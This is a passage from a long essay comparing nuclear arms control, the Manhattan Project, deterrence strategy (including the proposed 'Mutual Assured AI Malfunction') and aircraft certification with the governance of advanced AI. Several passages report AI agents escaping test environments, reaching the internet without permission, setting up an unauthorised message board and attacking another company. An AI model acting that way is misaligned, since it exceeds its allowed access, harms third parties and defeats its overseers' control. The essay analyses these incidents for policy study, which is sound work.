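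The difficulty of delivering a bomb also helped nuclear control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a country needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver one, and that export controls such as the Missile Technology Control Regime limit the trade in missiles. A country that evaded the inspectors still faced this obstacle, whereas someone who obtains the weights of a dangerous AI model needs only computers to run it.

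Sweden, South Africa, Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil decided mostly at home not to have nuclear weapons, Switzerland because of cost and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and these cases give that some support. But giving up a bomb removes one threat to everyone else, whereas a country that regulates only its own AI companies may still be harmed by a model built elsewhere.

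### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The essay says Israeli air strikes destroyed the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria. For Iraq, this is at best incomplete. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then built up a secret programme to enrich uranium. Historians still argue about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made the government more determined to get one.

Iraq was a member of the NPT throughout. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main research centre, Tuwaitha, to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and they found it where it should have been. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment elsewhere in the same complex. The inspectors had a right to see declared material but no practical way to look for anything Iraq had not declared.

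The IAEA learned how large Iraq's nuclear programme was only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors far wider powers than they had in any other country. The inspectors found equipment for enriching uranium with large magnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts considered obsolete.

The agency changed its rules in stages. In 1992 its board set the early deadline for design information that still applies, and confirmed that the agency could ask for special inspections. In 1993 the staff began a wider review, partly because of North Korea's false declaration. Some of the changes they wanted went beyond what countries had agreed to and needed a new legal text, which became the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which can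 point to a hidden plant even when no nuclear material is missing.

Both sides can therefore cite Iraq. Defenders of the IAEA can say that it found out what had gone wrong and fixed much of it within six years. Critics can reply that the agency needed a war to discover the problem, and that the remedy is still voluntary. The case matters for AI because the old inspections failed even though everything they checked was in order. An agency that visits only declared data centres could report full compliance for years while a government trains a forbidden model in an undeclared building.

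### How much 81 years of peace can prove

The other achievement is that nobody has fought a nuclear war. People usually credit arms control talks, hotlines, warnings about missile launches and careful deterrence, but a dangerous arrangement can also last 81 years by luck. A short calculation shows how hard it is to tell the difference.

If the chance of nuclear war is the same *p* every year, the probability of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)^81.

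| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Probability of 81 years without one | Odds in favour of 0.1% over this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | – |
| 1% | 0.44 | 2 to 1 |
| 3% | 0.08 | 11 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 59 to 1 |

The long peace is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%. It does little to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, because even at 1% the world had almost an even chance of getting through. Someone who started out thinking these two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 0.68. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 330 years of peace in total.

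The chance of a nuclear war in the next 81 years is 8% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 56% if it is 1%. An advocate's claim that the nuclear order "worked" is compatible with either rate.

The close calls are evidence separate from the fact that no nuclear war occurred. The essay describes several from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the United States sent fighters armed with nuclear weapons to protect it.

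Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis as dangerous as this one had a 0.2 probability of happening at some point if the yearly risk of nuclear war was 0.1%, and a 0.8 probability if the risk was 1%. The crisis then favours the higher figure by four to one. The years of peace favour the lower figure by two to one, so the combined evidence favours the higher figure by about two to one. The result depends on the invented numbers, but it shows how the evidence from one crisis can outweigh the evidence from eight decades without nuclear war.

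Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the odds were one in three and every other year since 1945 carried no risk, the average risk would still be about 0.4% a year. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and the NPT took effect in 1970, so neither can explain why the 1962 crisis did not end in war.

Institutions also had little to do with the safe outcome of a later false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported five American missiles with the highest level of confidence (Nazir and Imtiaz, *The Algorithm and the Bomb*). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack up the chain of command at once, but he correctly judged that the alarm was false.

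The close calls can also be read more hopefully, because somebody or something prevented war each time, and a system that catches its errors may be safer than it looks. Petrov's superiors might have doubted the alarm too, and historians disagree about how near the submarine came to firing. But if the last check was one officer's judgement, a government can't copy it when setting up an agency for AI.

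The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, and there is no reason to expect that. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) considers what the treaty's end means for nuclear forces and arms control. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, warns in its headline that luck can run out.

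### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear technology never took effect. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose study of it Hatz summarises, treat 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when influential people took radical proposals seriously, including one for the United States to give up its monopoly on the bomb. Before the first test, the physicist Niels Bohr had appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control. In 1946 an American government committee worked out a detailed scheme, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June.

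Under the Baruch Plan, countries would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The IAEA has a much smaller role, checking nuclear work that governments and companies carry out themselves. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a single international laboratory with the sole right to train the most powerful models.

Baruch proposed that no great power be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and the controls set up later. Each side would have had to trust the other during the interval. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

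Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the loss of support to growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. They conclude that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead.

That advice is sensible, but one failure can't establish it. Four causes that may each be present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and we have observed only one of them. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have rejected any plan, however fair, so we can't tell from this case alone whether the Baruch Plan failed because it was unfair or because he was determined to have a bomb. Better drafting could help a successor succeed if unfairness was the cause, but it would have made no difference if Stalin's determination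 was. In that case, what matters for AI is whether today's leaders in Washington and Beijing are equally determined.

A single case can show that something is possible, and in this one governments seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's idea of international control for emerging technologies, while admitting that countries would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty.

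### The institutions nobody copies

People seeking a model for governing AI tend to look at institutions that still exist. The IAEA is active and its director gives interviews, while the UN commission that debated the Baruch Plan closed in 1952 and is hardly ever mentioned. This produces survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted.

Suppose governments had made 20 attempts to control a dangerous technology, all with excellent scientific advice, and only four had lasted. The advice couldn't explain why those four lasted, because the 16 failures had it too. But someone who studied only the four would find excellent advice every time and might conclude that it caused their success. That person would also miss the most useful figure, the success rate of one in five.

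An agency's survival doesn't show that it succeeded, either. It may last because it controls a danger, or because it requires little of powerful members. The IAEA survived its failure in Iraq, and the five recognised nuclear powers have never had to let it inspect their weapons. To learn from the IAEA, we would have to compare it with failed bodies that faced similar problems and find out what it had that they lacked.

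The same bias affects the calculation about nuclear war, since people can study the record only if enough of them survive. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from 81 years without nuclear war. A war in 1962 would probably have left some historians alive, so the correction for that case may be small.

Success also came slowly. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the treaty that required most countries to accept full inspections took effect 13 years after that. China and France, both recognised nuclear powers, joined the treaty only in 1992. The Additional Protocol came 52 years after the first bombs. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had built tens of thousands of warheads.

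If the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year, the world had a 22% chance of fighting one before the NPT took effect and a 41% chance before the Additional Protocol. An account that starts with the finished system leaves out this risk, because we know the war didn't happen. People who propose a similar agency for AI don't know how the coming decades will turn out.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that their models left test environments and got onto the internet without permission, which worried officials in Washington but did no widespread harm. The essay argues that governments can't safely wait for a disaster. On the nuclear timetable, a treaty with full inspections would come 25 years after the disaster, and the first version of those inspections would miss a programme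 like Iraq's.

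## The Manhattan Project, arms races and deterrence as models for AI strategy

Governments also look to nuclear history to help decide how fast to develop AI, how much of the work to keep secret, and what to do about a rival who might get ahead. They usually draw on the Manhattan Project and the nuclear standoff that followed it.

### A crash programme for AI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They asked for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which obliges American suppliers to fill a project's orders before almost anyone else's. The Manhattan Project obtained a similar priority in September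 1942.

According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before the government made a major commitment, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after. The whole effort cost about $30 billion in 2016 prices. No other country made a comparable commitment during the war, which largely explains why the Americans finished first.

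AI companies don't lack money in this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project below $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres above $400 billion. A government would be adding to an effort that private investors had already started, though it could still provide things that companies can't easily buy, such as fast permits for power stations or a way to pool rivals' chips.

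Several people at the meeting objected that the comparison obscures who builds the technology. Private contractors did much of the work on the Manhattan Project too, and Ord's figure of 125,000 workers at its peak counts only the contractors' staff. But their only customer was the government, which owned the bombs and decided what to do with them. AI companies have their own investors and a worldwide market, and the contracts that the commission recommends would not give the government the same control.

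The two efforts also differ in their goal and end point. The Manhattan Project had to produce a weapon in time for the war, and a test explosion in July 1945 clearly showed that it had succeeded. The commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but also says they would surpass the best human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fail the second, so Congress might not know when to stop funding the project.

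Finishing first also did not give the United States a long lead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years later. It had a hydrogen bomb one to three years after the United States did, depending on which Soviet test counts, and an intercontinental missile about a year after.

### Secrets that didn't keep

The American government put its bomb laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos, New Mexico, but Soviet spies still got in. By one Soviet estimate, they obtained 10,000 typed pages of material. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed on detailed documents about the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years of work on its own bomb.

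Ord finds that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Some people have suggested that a leading developer could build more powerful AI first and then use its lead to make the technology safe. If ideas leak as fast as they did at Los Alamos, that lead could be gone before the safety work is done, so Ord concludes that researchers have to work on safety alongside capability. He acknowledges that the rate may not carry over to AI, because only the Soviets spied this well, and they had help from communist sympathisers in the West.

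Some secrets leaked because of the effort to keep them. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. On 12 August 1945 the US government published a report on the project. It then removed a sentence from the second version about reactor poisoning, in which by-products suppress the chain reaction. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

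One of the Manhattan Project's most valuable secrets was that a bomb was feasible, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it. The Soviet Union expanded its own programme immediately afterwards. A crash programme for AI couldn't begin with a comparable secret, because companies advertise what their models can do and Congress would debate the funding in public.

Advocates of secrecy draw the opposite lesson from Los Alamos. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* compares the theft of a model's weights to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every bomb made there. The comparison is fair about the stakes, since stolen weights are ready to run. But it makes Los Alamos a discouraging precedent, because secrecy failed there in wartime, at a remote site under military control. The stolen plans were also much harder to use than weights would be. The Soviet Union had detailed plans in 1945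 and still needed four years and a vast industry to explode a bomb.

### Szilard and the French paper

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep nuclear research secret before the Manhattan Project began. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and took out a secret patent on it the next year. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), it isn't clear whether Szilard wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither.

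The discovery of fission became public in January 1939, and Szilard began asking other physicists to hold back their results. Enrico Fermi, then in New York, did so reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and in April published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later. Grace concludes that the French paper led several powers to start weapons programmes.

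Szilard had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish evidence that graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and rejected it, so they had to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce. Secrecy may not deserve all the credit, because Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently didn't notice. Grace thinks Szilard's campaign probably slowed the German project, though it may not have mattered much, because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

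Voluntary secrecy failed in 1939 because one capable team declined to take part. An American crash programme in AI could impose secrecy on its own staff, but foreign developers could still publish their methods or release open-weight models.

### Which parts of AI are an arms race

In an arms race, rival states build weapons in response to each other, and one side's gain in security is the other's loss. Many scholars accept this description for some military uses of AI but not for AI as a whole. Rehman, in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, describes a use that fits. Nuclear powers hide missile submarines, and their rivals try to find them. AI could help the rivals detect faint traces in the water, or help the submarines stay hidden by running decoys that behave like them.

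Most uses of AI are not like this. If a Chinese hospital reads scans more accurately, no American is less safe. Rehman also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them at scale often matters more than whether it invented them. A country could therefore come second in the race to AGI and still benefit more than the winner.

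This line is hard to draw in practice. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so arms control inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts.

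In the same collection, Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Kreps worries most about a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, because governments could miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. A secret crash programme would add to the competitive pressure that worries Brundage without providing the openness that Kreps wants.

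### Racing against an imagined rival

Governments have sometimes raced against rivals who weren't racing. The Americans and British began their bomb programmes largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. But *Are you really in a race?* recounts that Germany decided in 1942 against an all-out effort. Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British spied on the German programme before the Normandy landings of 1944, given how much depended on whether Germany was racing.

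The next mistake was to overestimate the Soviet bomber fleet. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same long-range bombers past the crowd more than once. American analysts forecast a fleet of hundreds within a few years, and in 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. That summer, American U-2 spy planes began flying over Soviet bases and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied.

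After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans feared a "missile gap", and Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 election. But the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 not to build up its long-range missiles quickly. In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers.

The mistaken estimates don't fully explain the programmes, which continued after the facts came out. The United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered, partly because the war with Japan did. But James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, also told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. A government that has spent money on a race may be reluctant to admit that nobody is racing against it.

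Szilard couldn't have known in 1939 what Germany would decide three years later, and a Nazi bomb would have been a disaster, so it was reasonable to begin work on an American one. The more modest lesson for AI is that Congress should pay to find out whether China has a crash programme before funding one itself. Competition between Chinese and American companies doesn't show whether China has such a programme.

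### Four conditions for nuclear deterrence

Once both superpowers had the bomb, they came to rely on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In its simplest form, MAD depends on four conditions.

For nuclear deterrence to work, each side has to know roughly what forces the other has, and spy planes and satellites eventually let both count bombers and missile silos. The victim has to know who attacked, which is fairly easy when a missile's path leads back to its launch site. Enough of the victim's weapons have to survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate, which is why missiles are put on submarines. Both sides also have to recognise the act that would bring retaliation. A nuclear explosion over a city leaves little doubt, but smaller attacks are harder to judge. The superpowers never met these conditions perfectly,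 and they had several close calls.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed an AI counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, explains the reasoning in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and can then threaten its rivals, or lose control, which endangers everyone. Both outcomes are bad for its rivals, so they have good reason to threaten sabotage. They might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expects sabotage, the threat should deter them all from making a bid for dominance.

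| Condition | Under MAD | Under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visible forces | States can count most missiles and bombers | States can see large data centres, but not easily what they compute |
| Attributable attack | A missile's path points to the attacker | A cyberattack or a faulty part may not |
| Secure retaliation | Each side protects enough weapons to strike back | Each side's AI projects have to stay vulnerable |
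| Clear threshold | A nuclear attack | The start of fully automated AI research |

#### Visible forces

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Rivals can see these buildings but not the progress inside them. In 1949, paper filters on American aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, and some officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Rehman expects that no equivalent of those filters will detect the first superintelligence. The buildings may also become easier to hide if the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling.

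#### Attributable attack

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. Sabotage does ruin a training run whoever carries it out, but the victim may blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary hardware fault for an attack, and retaliate. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that covert attacks undermine deterrence by punishment. A state that can sabotage others secretly has little to fear from doing so too often.

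#### Secure retaliation

This condition differs the most between nuclear deterrence and MAIM. A nuclear power that hides and protects its submarines makes deterrence more stable, because it has less reason to fire first in a crisis. Under MAIM, hiding and protecting data centres weakens deterrence, because rivals can no longer stop the state's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

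A government can't follow this advice and also copy Los Alamos, because the better a crash programme kept out spies and saboteurs, the more it would alarm the rivals that MAIM is supposed to reassure. Protecting a model's weights from ordinary thieves adds to the problem, since some of the same measures would also keep out a foreign intelligence service.

#### A clear threshold

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise the threshold of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Abecassis objects that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if they had better ways to monitor each other.

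They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. They point out that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack without saying how severe it would have to be, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. They also compare vague thresholds with legal terms such as "reasonable", whose meaning courts decide, but no court decides when a foreign laboratory has automated too much of its research.

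### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM should not be judged by the conditions for MAD, because it relies on a threat to act first rather than to retaliate. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But if that is the right comparison, MAIM should be judged by the record of attacks on weapons programmes, which is mixed. Iraq, for example, built up a secret programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

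The Allied sabotage of Germany's heavy water supply during the war is a more encouraging case. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that produced it, and Ord isn't sure that enough ever reached Germany for a plutonium bomb. Germany depended on heavy water because its scientists had wrongly rejected graphite. Advanced AI chips also come from a narrow supply chain, which Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block for months or years. But a blockade would do less to stop a rival that already had enough chips.

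Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A state that gives up its AI project loses the project, and so does a state that suffers sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that dominance in AI is worth 100 to a government and stopping is worth 0. If it continues, rivals block it with probability *q*, and it then loses an amount *C*. Its expected gain is

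100 × (1 − *q*) − *C* × *q*.

| What the government loses if blocked | *C* | Continuing pays unless *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Some data centres | 10 | 0.91 |
| Data centres, trade and allies | 100 | 0.50 |
| Its cities, in a nuclear war | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Nuclear retaliation can deter even when it is unlikely. A threat to wreck data centres deters only if it is almost certain to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Escalating sabotage would show that rivals were serious and force the state to spend money on protection instead of research. In the calculation, this raises *C* and lowers the value of continuing. But harsher attacks also bring the two sides closer to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain,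 and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Other critics question whether states would have reason to attack at all. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that even a large lead would let a country defeat a nuclear power. The leading country could not test a disarming strike or a perfect missile defence under real conditions, and its rival could use decoys or find other ways to deliver its bombs.

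If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed government has much less to fear from a rival's superintelligence. The government might still attack, because, as Mueller argues, leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. For a similar reason, Rehman suggests that American officials should tone down their talk of AI wonder weapons.

Several critics also say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that clearer threats and better monitoring would reduce it. They are right that the risk exists without MAIM. But under MAIM governments would also prepare to carry out sabotage, and a government with an attack prepared may be quicker to use it on a false alarm. Their case for communication and verification is much stronger than their case for threats, and states could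 adopt both measures without threatening sabotage.

### Command and custody

In her September 2026 commentary for War on the Rocks, Gibbons uses the nuclear comparison to examine who makes dangerous decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may later help others cause large-scale harm. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree.

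She thinks the comparison fails because the checks on that person differ. Voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas AI executives answer to investors. This difference strengthens the case for outside control of AI releases.

Her second comparison is with "surety", the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under its control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a closed environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their task. Unlike warheads, AI agents can break out by themselves, so locks and guards designed to prevent theft and accidents cover only part of the problem. Gibbons thinks the nuclear standard is a useful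 measure of how carefully companies would have to guard their models if the models are as dangerous as some experts believe, but she questions whether anyone could meet it.

Gibbons writes that Einstein's biggest regret was signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. He may have blamed himself too much. Grace finds that the letter led to a government committee, but the committee doesn't appear to have caused the Manhattan Project's later acceleration. Ord gives more of the credit to British research and to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who flew to the United States to find out why the Americans had ignored that research.

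### Harm without a Hiroshima

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter rather than to the sudden catastrophe of a bomb. After a nuclear war, smoke could block sunlight, causing crops to fail and people to starve far from any explosion. The essay argues that AI already disrupts society in a similarly indirect way, as disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms deepen political divisions and fake media weaken democratic debate.

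Harm of this kind would make the strategies in this section much less useful. A crash programme can't win a race that has no finish, and a country can't use threats of sabotage to deter damage that builds up through millions of ordinary uses, many of them within its own borders. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda also says AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may spread more as electricity and aviation did.

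A society can suffer a slow harm, such as disinformation, for years and still face a sudden one, such as an engineered pandemic. The two kinds of harm need different institutions, since staff who watch for secret training runs in foreign data centres would not be much help to an election official dealing with fake videos.

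## Aircraft certification and drug approval as models for releasing AI

Crash programmes and threats of sabotage treat AI as a weapon, whereas Amodei, in his June 2026 essay, thinks that AI at its present stage is best compared to cars, aircraft and drugs. A modern economy needs these products, but they can kill large numbers of people if they are badly designed or operated. He thinks the most powerful systems may later, "perhaps relatively soon", look more like nuclear material that could be turned into a weapon.

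### A different precedent for each stage

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed the important risks. Anthropic had the same trouble with its own voluntary policy. He writes that a company with a fixed list of requirements may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little.

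He believes the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. A qualified outside body would test frontier models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report safety incidents promptly. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply above a compute threshold, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

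The power to block a release goes further than rival plans do. OpenAI's blueprint of the same month would also require a federal evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator couldn't stop a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if the evaluation missed a deadline. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), a White House executive order set up a formally voluntary process for assessing frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law.

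Amodei's three examples differ more than his essay suggests.

| Product | Before sale in the United States | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | The maker itself certifies that the car meets federal standards | The regulator tests samples and can order a recall |
| Aircraft | The regulator approves the design and the factory | The regulator can order repairs or ground the type |
| Drugs | The regulator approves the drug after trials on patients | Doctors report side effects, and the regulator can withdraw the drug |

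Road accidents kill around 40,000 Americans a year, far more than airline accidents do, yet carmakers don't need approval before selling a new model. We therefore can't tell which kind of regulator a product needs from the amount of harm it can do. Amodei's plan resembles how aircraft and drugs are regulated, while cars are closer to a precedent for its opponents.

Amodei's idea that the right precedent changes with capability is reasonable, since rules for a weak model may be useless for a strong one. But he would move to stricter measures when AI threatens humanity rather than "just" public safety, and when the danger begins may matter more than how large it is. A badly designed aircraft harms nobody in the factory, so a regulator can wait until the maker wants to fly it, whereas plutonium is dangerous as soon as the wrong person has it. A model becomes more like plutonium once a thief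 could do great harm with its weights, or once it can do harm during its own tests, and both could happen long before it threatens humanity. Amodei's plan partly allows for this by requiring developers to secure their weights, which has no close counterpart in aircraft certification.

A regulator modelled on the FAA might also open just when Amodei would want to replace it with something stricter. He thinks a year or two of further progress could produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that Congress can take several years to act. He proposes laying the foundations for a faster response now, but doesn't say what evidence should trigger the move to stricter regulation.

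### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A manufacturer begins by asking the FAA to approve a design. The two agree on the standards that apply, which range from wing strength to aisle width. If the design has a feature that the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then has to show that the design meets every requirement.

Engineers analyse what could fail. In one top-down method, described in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), they start with an unwanted event, such as the loss of all control over the tail, and trace it back to possible causes such as broken parts, human errors and weather. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) says that no single failure should prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Engineers also have to assume that more failures will follow on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable.

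The worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it has to be. Regulators allow a "major" failure, one that makes the crew's work noticeably harder, about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic failure only once in a billion. The training company Sassofia (2024) explains that a catastrophic failure has to be so unlikely that nobody expects one over the working lives of all aircraft of that type combined.

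Tests come next. The wings have to carry one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and the manufacturer has to show that passengers can leave a full cabin in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Test pilots then fly the aircraft to its limits. If it passes, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

A factory can build a good design badly, so the FAA also approves the manufacturer's production system, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it carries passengers. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines and manufacturers report faults. The FAA can respond with an airworthiness directive, which orders the owners of all aircraft of that type to inspect or repair them.

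The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of aircraft accidents. It can't write rules or fine anyone, and it is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions. Amodei's plan has counterparts to the approval and the reports, but not to this independent investigator.

### Why test flights can't prove that an aircraft is safe

People often quote the target as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as if it applied to the whole aircraft. It applies to each way of failing. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the reasoning. Regulators want failures of an aircraft's systems to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. They assume that about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, and they divide the allowance equally among them:

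(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per hour.

Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total. If a particular failure occurs at its limit, we would expect it to happen 0.06 times in those hours. If all 100 failures occurred at their limits, we would expect six fatal accidents. Real aircraft should do better, because few of the failures come close to the limit.

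Test flights alone can't show that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours. If it happens at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of flying *n* hours without seeing it is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, engineers need this probability to be at most 0.05, so *rn* must be about 3. For a rate of one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a hundred aircraft flying day and night more than 3,400 years.

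Certifiers rely on analysis of parts they understand. For example, if a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent pumps will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Testers can establish the failure rate for one pump with about 300,000 hours of failure-free running, spread over many pumps, and then multiply the two pumps' rates to find how often both will fail. This calculation is valid only if the pumps fail independently, which they might not if dirty fuel can block both.

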